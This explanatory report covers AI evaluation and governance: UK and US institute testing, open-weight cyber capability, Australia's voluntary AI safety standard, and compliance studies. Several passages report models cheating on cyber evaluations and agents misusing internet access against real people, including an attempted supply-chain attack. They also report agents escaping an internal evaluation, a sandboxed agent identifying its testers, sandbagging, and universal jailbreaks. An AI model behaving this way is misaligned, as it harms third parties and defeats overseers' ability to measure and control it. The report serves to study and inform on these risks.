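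An uplift study measures more directly how much a model helps a person. It gives one group the model and ordinary tools such as internet search, and compares it with a group that has only the ordinary tools. Suppose 120 people with modest computing skills attempt a practice break-in, and 6 of the 60 without the model succeed, compared with 12 of the 60 with it. The success rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. But the calculation used earlier for the hiring tool gives a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 5.0 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the model may have slightly hindered people or made them five times as likely to succeed. At the same success rates, each group would need about 104 people before the interval excluded a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

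The British institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). The study looks at attackers below expert level, because there was little evidence on how much AI increases the threat they pose.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty partly to timing. In its interviews with 16 experts on uplift studies, a recurring problem was that the models, the ordinary tools and people's skill with AI all keep changing. A control group that has "only a search engine" may now read an AI-written answer at the top of every page. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time a careful trial is finished.

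### Testing safeguards and reporting the results

Most frontier models refuse dangerous requests, so institutes test the refusals separately from the underlying ability. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It reported that the technique worked against the best-defended systems. In October it assessed a different safeguard for open-weight protein models, leaving hazardous material out of the training data. This was effective, but further training could undo it, which is a serious limit for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

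AISI gives its findings to the developers and, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, to national security partners and other countries. It has fairly good reason to publish only part of this work, since a detailed report on a jailbreak also shows readers how to carry it out. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding hazardous details and test data.

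### A published result: open-weight models and cyber-attacks

In July 2026 AISI published an evaluation of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

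This limits what any single company's safety framework can do, however strict it is. When a closed model passes a cyber threshold, its developer can add filters, watch for misuse and ban accounts. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, anyone can run it without those safeguards. On these figures, the closed model's safeguards give defenders perhaps half a year to repair their systems.

The evaluation covers only cyber skills, and success on test tasks does not prove that a model could damage a real hospital or bank. AISI also reported that month that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, so raw scores are less trustworthy unless someone reads the records of what the agents did. The comparison over time is probably more reliable than any individual score because the institute can test many developers' models in much the same way, but a change in how much the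 models cheat would distort it.

### When the testers had an accident

Testing models for dangerous abilities carries its own risks. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and that the agents misused it in a small number of runs. One of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will use.

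The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and got help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It tightened control over internet access, began to monitor evaluations in real time, and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. These measures reflect ordinary responsible AI practices, which include assessing the impact beforehand, watching the system while it runs, and being able to stop it. A government laboratory needs these practices as much as a company does, and the institute didn't have enough of them in place before the incident.

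The changes also make the tests less realistic. An agent without open internet access can do less harm, but a real attacker's agent would have that access.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts a model's behaviour only if the model would act the same way when it isn't being tested. In the 2010s, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they ran. Engineers designed that software deliberately, but a model may learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

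Test environments often contain plenty of clues that an agent is being tested. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and took some steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Testers therefore can't assume that a capable agent is unaware of being tested, though this test doesn't prove that such awareness would change the agent's behavior.

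A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects some results more than others. If a model completes a difficult cyber-attack without cheating, it has the ability, whether or not it thought it was being tested. A poor score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model might be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tried ten methods for detecting this. Good conduct in a test is also hard to interpret, since a model that suspects it is being watched may behave better than usual. Standards that rely on a model failing dangerous tasks or resisting temptation therefore need other evidence, such as records of how it behaves in real use, which are mostly held by the developer.

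### The American centre's names

The US AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice in three years. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The new name therefore doesn't mean that the centre tests only systems more intelligent than people.

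The US centre's duties barely changed with its latest name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats much of what the US Department of Commerce wrote in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to evaluate American and foreign systems, concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Its examples of risks do not include unfair treatment of job applicants. Britain's institute also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, in February 2025. The network of AI safety institutes now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

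Money and independence probably matter more than the name. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader, after a director hired in April 2026 lasted only days and the next resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Buyers and other countries' regulators can't use those reports unless they are published. Two former officials said that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

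### Testing practice becomes guidance

The institutes spent two or three years working out how to test models and are now writing their methods down. In early 2026 the American centre published NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until 31 March. It noted that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

*NIST benchmark reliability*, one response from Princeton, argues that benchmarks measure almost nothing but accuracy, and that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a system is reliable. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks. One always fails the same 20, so its owner can learn not to use it for those. The other has an 80% chance of completing each task, so it would get a given task right three times in a row only about 51% of the time. Both get the same benchmark score, but most businesses would much prefer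 the first.

The international network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, building on the American draft. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as guidance for third-party evaluators. It covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, keep results comparable, and do elicitation, and what logs to keep. NAAIMES (2026) also distinguishes these methods from other evaluations, including uplift studies and tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The document is closer to a laboratory manual than to a safety standard. If two institutes follow it, a difference between their results is more likely to reflect a difference between the models, but they still have no agreed score at which a model is too dangerous.

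AISI released its Engineering Playbook in June. The playbook's five layers cover tests, the isolation of risky agents, connections to developers' models, the researchers' working platform, and the computing power to run very large models. It is meant for anyone who wants to build a testing operation, and it links to open-source code for some parts. AISI's main testing software, Inspect, has been free since 2024 and comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Among independent evaluators, METR has built its own platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research has replaced its in-house system with it. Shared tools can become a standard without being formally adopted, but a fault in Inspect could affect several supposedly independent results at once.

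In October the institute turned to developers' own practices. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI plans to work with industry on new practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and says it isn't seeking to impose requirements. The government took much the same approach in October 2023, when it collected companies' practices without requiring them, but the institute now has three years of its own test results to draw on.

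The American centre turned to uplift in November. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft, SP 2400-801, open for comment until 22 February 2027. Guidance could be quite useful because developers' thresholds often depend on how much a model helps an attacker, and the size of the test groups or the choice of ordinary tools can change the measured result. NIST has also issued key practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate models, a subject that would have seemed obscure before the summer of 2026.

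### What tests and company practice each miss

A government that relied on tests alone would know a lot about one version of a model, but only on a few dates. AISI lists events after release that might call for a new test, such as further training, a new connection to the web or an outsider's discovery of a better way to use the model. Only the developer reliably knows about further training and new connections as they happen. A test also can't show whether a bank supervises the model it has bought, or whether anyone reads the complaints. And a test shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm during development. When OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation, the company's own controls were the only ones in place.

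Relying on company practice alone has a different drawback. A developer could follow its framework exactly and still test too weakly or set the threshold too high, as with the hiring firm that wrote 0.6 in its plan. A single company also couldn't easily have measured the gap between open and closed models, since it rarely has access to its rivals' unreleased systems and has an interest in the result.

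The Associated Press story compares AI testing with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The AI institutes test models and publish some of the results, but set no standard for the product. Carmakers also need good factories, because a crash test examines only a few of the millions of cars the public drives. Testing is more informative for AI models in one respect, because copies of a model are identical in a way that cars are not. But people can connect those copies to different tools and give them very different work.

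Government tests and company practice depend on each other most when a result is bad. An institute can tell a developer that its safeguards failed, but neither the British nor the American institute can order the company to delay the release. Whether the release is delayed depends on the developer's framework and on whoever has the authority to delay it.

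## Australia's voluntary standard and the guidance that followed it, 2024 to 2026

Government institutes test a small number of frontier models but don't check how shops, banks and hospitals use AI day to day. Australia wrote its first AI safety standard mainly for organisations like these and based it almost entirely on responsible AI practice. The Australian Government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in September 2024, with ten guardrails and 116 numbered requirements. On the same day it proposed ten compulsory guardrails for high-risk uses, and nine of them closely matched the voluntary ones. In October 2025 it rewrote the standard as shorter guidance, and in December it set the compulsory guardrails aside.

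### Who wrote the standard, and from what

The National AI Centre, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, issued the standard. The centre credits three research bodies with helping to create it: CSIRO's digital research arm Data61, the Human Technology Institute and the Gradient Institute. About twenty other organisations and individuals advised on it or reviewed the draft, including the consumer group Choice, the competition regulator and Standards Australia, the national standards body.

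Much of the voluntary standard's content came from abroad. Its notes link more than half of the requirements to a clause or control of ISO/IEC 42001, and a few others to NIST's framework. A company that followed the standard would therefore have done a good part of the work for an ISO certificate. The government cited trade as one reason for borrowing so much, since an Australian company that sells overseas would rather not run two systems for managing the same risks. The standard also uses icons to link the requirements to Australia's AI Ethics Principles.

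The first version of the standard concentrates on deployers. Businesses told the government during drafting that deployers, who make up most of the Australian companies using AI, needed advice most. Nearly every guardrail has a box on what deployers should ask of their suppliers and put in the contract. The government left the more complex guidance for developers to the next version.

### The ten guardrails

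Most of the guardrails turn practices from the previous six years into instructions:

| Guardrail | One thing the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Gives leaders responsibility for AI that they cannot delegate or outsource |
| 2. Risk management | Sets its own limit on acceptable risk, and reassesses a system when its use changes |
| 3. Data and security | Records where each system's data came from and what rights it has to use them |
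| 4. Testing and monitoring | Tests each system against measurable criteria before launch |
| 5. Human control | Gives a competent person the authority to intervene |
| 6. Telling users | Discloses when people are dealing with AI or when AI helps to make a decision about them |
| 7. Challenge | Puts someone in charge of complaints and requests for a remedy |
| 8. Supply chain | Tells the supplier about faults, incidents and unexpected bias |
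| 9. Records | Keeps an inventory of its AI systems, with test results and review dates |
| 10. Stakeholders | Finds out whom its systems could affect and what those people need |

Some requirements are easy to check. An inspector could ask for the inventory under guardrail 9 and see whether the hiring tool is in it. Others depend heavily on judgment. Under guardrail 1, an organisation provides "sufficient resources" to use AI safely, and two sensible inspectors could disagree about whether one part-time employee is enough.

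Following the guardrails can lead an organisation to decide against using AI. In one of the standard's four fictional examples, a chain of shops considers facial recognition to catch shoplifters. The supplier advertises 99% accuracy. With about 300 visitors a day, the system could wrongly identify three people a day, or roughly 1,100 a year. Staff then ask whether the figure holds for everyone and learn that accuracy drops to 95% for particular racial groups, so the error rate for those groups is five times as high. The supplier also can't explain where its data came from, and the chain decides not to buy the system.

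### Guardrail 4 in detail

The requirements on testing and monitoring are the closest the standard comes to a method that someone else could audit. In order, an organisation does the following:

1. It writes acceptance criteria, which are the results that would show it has adequately controlled each harm it identified. Each criterion has to be specific, objective and verifiable, with a threshold and a link to at least one harm.
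2. It records the criteria in a registry, along with its reasons for choosing them and for thinking them adequate.
3. It writes a test plan that covers every criterion, for both the model and the whole system. The test data should resemble real use and must not come from the training data. For systems built on large language models, the plan includes red-teaming.
4. It writes a test report with the result of each test case, the causes of any failures, and whether to fix them before launch or later.
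5. The person accountable for the system authorises the launch, once the system meets all the criteria.
6. After launch, it keeps monitoring the criteria, gives people a way to report harm, and keeps logs that an auditor could read.
7. It decides whether the system needs regular audits and writes down the decision. If it does, the development team should not lead them.

In another of the fictional examples, a manufacturer builds a camera system that warns staff about spills, obstructions and people in unsafe places. Its acceptance criteria include detecting more than 90% of hazards, keeping false alarms below 30% of all alarms, and running at least 99.5% of the time over three months. The system also has to understand at least 90% of spoken commands across different accents.

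A system that caught 91 of 100 hazards could meet those criteria while raising up to 38 false alarms and being out of action for nearly 11 hours in three months. The manufacturer judges for itself whether missing nine hazards in a hundred is tolerable. That depends on the hazards, since missing a puddle is much less serious than missing a person standing under a crane.

The company tests the cameras with staged hazards and measures false alarms in a small supervised pilot. The pilot produces far too many false alarms because the lighting, camera angles and wall colours differ from those in the training data. The developers retrain the system and replace the speech software, which had trouble with some workers' accents. Months later, the warehouses take on new machinery, the cameras miss hazards the system wasn't trained to detect, and workers report several near misses. Testing before launch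 could not have caught this problem because the machinery wasn't there yet.

Guardrail 4 requires more than the ISO control on testing, because the organisation has to justify each threshold in writing. The hiring firm that chose an impact ratio of 0.6 would have to explain why 0.6 was enough, and an auditor or a court could question the explanation. But the organisation doesn't have to show the registry to anyone. The guardrail also sets no minimum number of tests. If the manufacturer staged 20 hazards and the cameras detected 19, the system would pass with 95%, although its true detection rate could be as low as 75%.

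### The standard's own chatbot

The standard's longest example, which appears twice, is about NewCo, a fictional online retailer with 50 employees and $3.5 million in turnover. NewCo expects to sell more than 10,000 units of a new product in a month, and its head of sales wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, returns and discount codes.

In the first version, NewCo ignores the standard. The head of sales picks an off-the-shelf chatbot after some online research and launches it within a week. To increase sales, the chatbot offers discounts above the agreed rate, but only to customers who say they are male. The customer service team has never heard of these discounts and refuses to honour them. The story spreads through a Reddit thread, thousands of customers complain, and NewCo may have broken consumer, privacy and discrimination law.

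In the second version, the head of sales has had training and takes responsibility for the chatbot (guardrail 1). She asks staff and outsiders what could go wrong (guardrail 10). Before launch, she tests the chatbot with a planned discount, and it fails the company's agreed fairness criterion (guardrail 4). After a risk assessment (guardrail 2), she restricts the chatbot to staff. They use it to find documents while they answer customers, and customer satisfaction goes up.

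The story covers only half of the guardrails. If NewCo later let the chatbot talk to customers, the company would also need someone with the authority to switch it off (guardrail 5) and a notice that customers are dealing with AI (guardrail 6). A customer who had lost a discount would need a way to contest the loss (guardrail 7). NewCo would tell the supplier about the bias (guardrail 8) and record the chatbot and its failed test in its inventory (guardrail 9).

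The example illustrates testing before launch well. It is less convincing as evidence that the standard would have prevented the harm, because the test is fictional and its result was invented. A real tester might have tried 20 conversations without mentioning gender. The example also doesn't say what the fairness criterion was. The person who approves the chatbot also proposed it, and her sales depend on it. She makes a good decision in the example, but guardrail 4 doesn't require a second opinion on the launch.

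### The compulsory guardrails proposed the same day

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced the voluntary standard together with its paper on compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The paper described the existing regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It also reported an overwhelming view in earlier submissions that voluntary compliance with the ethics principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings.

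The government proposed three ways to make the guardrails legally binding. It could add them to existing laws one field at a time, pass a framework law and amend existing laws to fit, or write a new AI Act for the whole economy. The guardrails would have applied to both developers and deployers, and the government also asked how they should apply to general-purpose models.

The first nine guardrails in the two sets closely matched, so a company that adopted the voluntary standard would be preparing for the expected law. The tenth guardrail in the voluntary standard was about engaging with the people a system affects, while the tenth in the compulsory set was conformity assessment against the other nine. The developer, a third party or a government body could carry out this assessment, according to *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*, a summary by the law firm Clayton Utz.

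That difference largely determined what the voluntary standard could achieve. Under guardrail 9, a company keeps records so that third parties can assess its compliance, but the standard did not assign any third party to do so. Several of the standard's requirements describe the paperwork as preparation for conformity assessments that the government might later require.

The same people worked on both texts, which helps explain the match. *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, names four members of the temporary expert group that advised on the mandatory guardrails. They include the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall and Bill Simpson-Young of Gradient, which had helped create the voluntary standard.

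Consultation ran for only four weeks, from 5 September to 4 October 2024. In *Taking responsibility*, written for the law firm MinterEllison, Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) noted that the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October. The corporate regulator, ASIC, supported compulsory guardrails in high-risk settings. Its *Submission to DISR AI guardrails discussion paper* (2024) acknowledged likely gaps in how existing law prevents AI risks, particularly while companies are developing a system. The technology trade body AIIA (2024), which had also advised on the voluntary standard and so was familiar with its practices, did not want the government to require third-party audits. It argued that capable companies should be able to show compliance through their own internal processes.

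### From ten guardrails to six practices

Companies found the standard useful, but after consulting through 2024 and 2025, the National AI Centre reported that most industry stakeholders wanted something shorter and easier to act on, in versions for technical and non-technical readers. The yearly Responsible AI Index had also found a gap between what organisations said about responsible AI and what they did. In October 2025 the Australian Government published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which condenses the ten guardrails into six practices and extends them to developers.

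| Practice | Mostly from guardrails | One addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | 1, 5 | Developers document what they owe to firms that build on their models |
| 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly | 7, 10 | Developers give deployers a way to report harm and unexpected behaviour |
| 3. Measure and manage risks | 2 | Organisations report serious incidents to regulators or the public |
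| 4. Share essential information | 6, 8, 9 | Developers of general-purpose models share their tests for dangerous capabilities |
| 5. Test and monitor | 3, 4 | Developers of general-purpose models test for risks such as cyber-attack |
| 6. Maintain human control | 5 | Organisations plan how they would shut a system down |

The guidance comes in two versions. The Australian Government wrote the shorter one, called Foundations, for organisations that are new to AI or use it in low-risk ways. It has 13 actions for getting started, such as writing an AI policy and keeping a register of systems, and 17 next steps. Foundations lists testing a system before launch among the first actions, but leaves risk assessments for each use to the next steps. A small firm that stopped after the first 13 would have to use a general risk screening and an assessment of how its systems could affect people to decide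 what to test for.

The longer version, for governance professionals and technical experts, has 74 items, many with several parts. Most apply to everyone. Eleven are labelled for developers, and only one, on reporting faults and unwanted bias back to the developer, is labelled for deployers alone. This split helps the shop with a chatbot because the developer is responsible for building the mechanism that lets a person interrupt the chatbot, and both are responsible for training the staff who will use it.

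According to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*, a Data61 team led the drafting of the parts of the guidance on transparency, explainability and labelling AI-generated content. The guidance also takes its definitions of responsible AI and evaluation from research by the CSIRO scientists who built the earlier catalogues of patterns and metrics.

### Screening questions

An organisation first has to decide which of its systems need the most care. The longer guidance has 12 questions for this, on a system's technical design, purpose, setting, data, autonomy and adaptability. They include whether the system makes decisions that have a legal or significant effect on someone, whether it affects children, and whether it works without meaningful human oversight. Each yes suggests a higher risk.

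The questions can fail to separate systems that could do little harm from those that could do a lot. The shop's chatbot runs on a large language model, so its workings are opaque and people can easily use it for other purposes. If it answers customers at night with no staff on duty, it also operates autonomously. The answer could therefore be yes to four or five questions, even though the chatbot mostly tells people when their parcel will arrive. A bank's lending model might get about the same number of yes answers and do far more damage.

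The organisation therefore has to weigh the answers instead of counting them. Unlike Canadian federal departments, whose scores trigger fixed rules, Australian companies set their own boundary. Under the guidance, a use that needs "enhanced practices" should still get an independent review of its tests, though the reviewers may come from inside the company.

### What the rewrite lost

The guidance roughly keeps the standard's headings but omits much of the detail, although the government says it includes all the practices. Organisations now only have to define "clear acceptance criteria and test methodologies" that suit the system's use and risks. They no longer have to set a threshold for each harm or justify it in writing. The guidance also omits the four worked examples and the rule against testing a system on its training data.

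The standard warned organisations not to let the benefits of AI distract them from possible harm. Under the guidance, they also consider the consequences of not deploying a system. This is reasonable for a hospital, since rejecting a good diagnostic tool can hurt patients, but the head of sales at a company like NewCo could use it as another argument for launching on time.

The government published a crosswalk, a table that matches each old requirement with its new place, to help organisations that had already adopted the standard. Some of the references are wrong. The entry for setting a risk tolerance leads to an item on staff training, and two entries on the Online Safety Act lead to item 3.5.2, which doesn't exist. The wrong numbers probably come from an earlier draft. Readers can find the right items with some searching, but mistakes like these would cause trouble if anybody certified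 companies against the text.

### Why the government set the compulsory version aside

On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan, which relied on existing law instead of compulsory guardrails. Johnson (2025) reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that ministers had paused work on the guardrails and given business what it wanted. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*. Weatherall, who had sat on the expert group, was defending a proposal she had helped to shape.

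The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the official reasons in *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter, which does not mention the guardrails. The chapter describes Australian law as strong and largely "technology-neutral", meaning that a ban on misleading customers applies whether a person or a chatbot misleads them. It says regulators know their fields and can respond as problems appear. A new AI Safety Institute would test models, watch for harms and advise the regulators, who would still enforce the law. The government also wanted the economic benefits of AI, and argued that clearer advice on existing law would help businesses that were unsure about their liability.

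Decent evidence supports part of this. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered the hotel comparison site Trivago to pay $44.7 million because its ranking algorithm had favoured booking sites that paid it more, while its advertising promised the best deal. The court did not need an AI law to make that order. The government was also still updating the older laws, and new transparency rules for some automated decisions take effect under privacy law on 10 December 2026.

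But most of these laws work only after someone has suffered harm, noticed it and traced it to a company. Trivago's customers could compare prices, but a job applicant rejected by a biased tool usually can't see other applicants' results and may not know that the company used a tool. The compulsory guardrails would have required the company to tell her about the tool, give her a way to object and keep the records she would need as evidence. The plan contained no general substitute for those duties and no explanation of why the department had called the regulatory system unfit for purpose 15 months earlier.

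Greens senator David Shoebridge also criticised the plan, saying Australians deserved "real protections, not glib assurances", as quoted in Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*. One expert in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* worried that technology companies would conclude they could put profit before safety. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that supporters praised the plan's focus on innovation and economic opportunity.

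A more practical objection is that companies plan around the law they expect. ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* argues that predictable regulation matters for innovation and that erratic behaviour is a poor option for a country with little influence over the AI industry. A firm that had spent money in 2024 preparing for conformity assessments learned in 2025 that there would be none. The government had said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the prime minister announced compulsory safeguards after all on 10 November 2026.

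### Rules for the government's own agencies

The government went further with its own agencies, which it can instruct without passing a law. Its Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government has applied to most federal agencies since September 2024. Each agency must name officials who are accountable for the policy and publish a statement on how it uses AI. A revised version in December 2025 added an internal register of AI uses, and impact assessments for the more significant ones. A separate technical standard covers testing.

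The practices are much the same as those for companies:

| | Companies | Federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Compulsory under government policy |
| Accountable person | Recommended | Required |
| Register of AI systems | Recommended | Required for uses within the policy's scope |
| Public statement on AI use | No general statement, though organisations should disclose particular uses | Required |
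| Outside certificate | None | None |

The public statement is probably the most useful difference, because a journalist or a member of parliament can read it and ask why it leaves out a system the agency is known to use. A company's register normally stays inside the company. But the government checks itself under this policy, and the statement includes little about how well a system works, so an agency could publish a complete and honest statement about a tool that makes too many mistakes.

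### Whether "standard" was the right word

The Australian text could still count as a standard without a pass mark, since ISO/IEC 42001 has no pass mark for safety either and is plainly a standard. Both set out how an organisation should run its processes, and many of the Australian requirements are precise enough for an outsider to check. Guardrail 4, with its registry of criteria and signed approvals, is more exacting than some formal standards.

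The Australian standard provided no way to check whether an organisation had met it. An organisation needs all ten guardrails to "completely adopt" the standard, but no one was responsible for confirming that it had, and no rule set how many missing records would amount to failure. A company could do half the work and announce that it followed the standard, and a customer would have had trouble telling. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an accredited auditor would at least have sampled the records.

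The word "safety" in the title of the 2024 standard is harder to justify than the word "standard", because each organisation sets its own limits on harm, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. "Guidance" is a more accurate name, and the government dropped both words from the title in its 2025 rewrite, although two definitions still refer to "this standard".

The old name did have some practical value. A buyer can write "complies with the Voluntary AI Safety Standard" into a contract and sue if the supplier doesn't comply, whereas a supplier that promises to follow guidance it is free to adapt has made a vaguer commitment. A company that falsely advertised its compliance with the standard would also risk breaking the consumer law against misleading statements. To prove the claim false, though, the regulator would first have to work out what full compliance requires.

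## Whether organisations follow voluntary standards, and whether harm falls

Surveys and compliance studies show fairly consistently that organisations do only part of what they claim to do under voluntary standards. Even full compliance may not reduce harm if a standard covers the wrong things. There is almost no direct evidence on whether voluntary AI standards reduce harm, so the best guide is what happened when chemical companies and manufacturers adopted similar standards from the late 1980s onwards. Those results are mixed and seem to depend a good deal on who checked compliance.

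### What Australian organisations report

The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024*, produced by the market research firm Fifth Quadrant and sponsored by the National AI Centre, surveyed 413 people with significant influence over their organisation's AI strategy. They were recruited from a commercial panel and completed a 15-minute online questionnaire in March and April 2024. All worked for organisations with at least 20 employees that used AI or were introducing it. On average across Australia's eight AI ethics principles, 78% of respondents agreed that their organisation's systems matched the principle, but only 29% of organisations had put in place the example practice that Fifth Quadrant chose for it.

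The gap of 49 points depends partly on which practices the firm picked. For privacy, it compared the 84% who said their systems complied with privacy and security rules with the 31% who had reported security vulnerabilities in AI systems. An organisation that has found no vulnerabilities has nothing to report, so those two answers don't conflict. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) covers 418 people recruited in the same way in April and May 2025, and some of its questions allow closer comparisons:

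| What respondents agreed with | Share | Closest practice in the survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can challenge our AI systems through a timely process | 80% | Developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions | 36% |
| We have robust processes to minimise unfair treatment | 76% | Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 41% |
| Our leaders can be held accountable for our AI systems | 81% | Established clearly designated roles for responsible AI | 25% |
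| We can show and explain how our algorithms work | 76% | Developed materials explaining inputs and decisions | 42% |

The average gap across these four pairs is still about 42 points. The gap in the first row is the hardest to dismiss, although some organisations may have had an informal process, such as a monitored email address. Other gaps depend more on how practice is measured. Fifth Quadrant reports a 35-point gap between confidence and practice on human oversight, but this falls to 21 points if practice means the 37% who had any mechanism for human intervention, rather than the 23% who had a more specialised one.

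The average score barely changed between the two surveys, from 44 out of 100 to 43, even though the Voluntary AI Safety Standard came out in between. Seven months is a short time to change how a company works, so this is weak evidence against the standard. The score is also an odd measure because it gives an organisation two points for each practice it has implemented and one for each it plans to implement. An organisation that planned all 45 practices and had implemented none would score 50 and be placed in the segment called "Implementing".

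In 2025, 33% of respondents said their organisation had the Australian standard in place. Only 25% had designated roles for responsible AI, so at least about a quarter of the organisations with the standard lacked a basic part of its first guardrail. ISO's management standard for AI was in place at 36%, a surprisingly high share for a document that was then 16 months old. The survey had no question on whether "in place" meant that the organisation had a certificate, followed the text or only had a copy.

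Fifth Quadrant later put the index online so that any organisation could assess itself. According to its *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, nearly 250 did so and averaged 44, the same as the national panel. The firm takes this as a sign that the national figure is about right. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the two groups were distributed differently. Of the organisations that assessed themselves online, 31% were in the lowest segment, compared with 17% of the panel, and 21% were in the highest, compared with 12%.

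Of the self-assessors, 45% had a committee for AI risk or governance, but only 20% had robust processes for detecting unintended consequences and declining performance in a live system. The engineers CSIRO interviewed in 2021 had much the same weakness.

### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses public evidence, so its findings don't depend on survey respondents' honesty or knowledge of their own company. Fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders attack their models in tests, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting on safety. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators and searched what the companies had published up to the end of 2024. Two people independently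 scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They disagreed on about a quarter, which the whole team settled by discussion.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every risk named in the commitment. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores in the same section fit the lower figure.)

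A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Other scores are probably too high. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, largely because companies that generated neither got full marks. All 16 also earned a point for belonging to the same government consortium.

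The study can't show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, part of a high score reflects what a company would have done anyway. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, including what they changed because of it.

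### A compulsory audit with few published results

Compliance can be hard to see even when a rule is law. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to behave like job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

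The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could use identical software and reach different answers because one gives the score more weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

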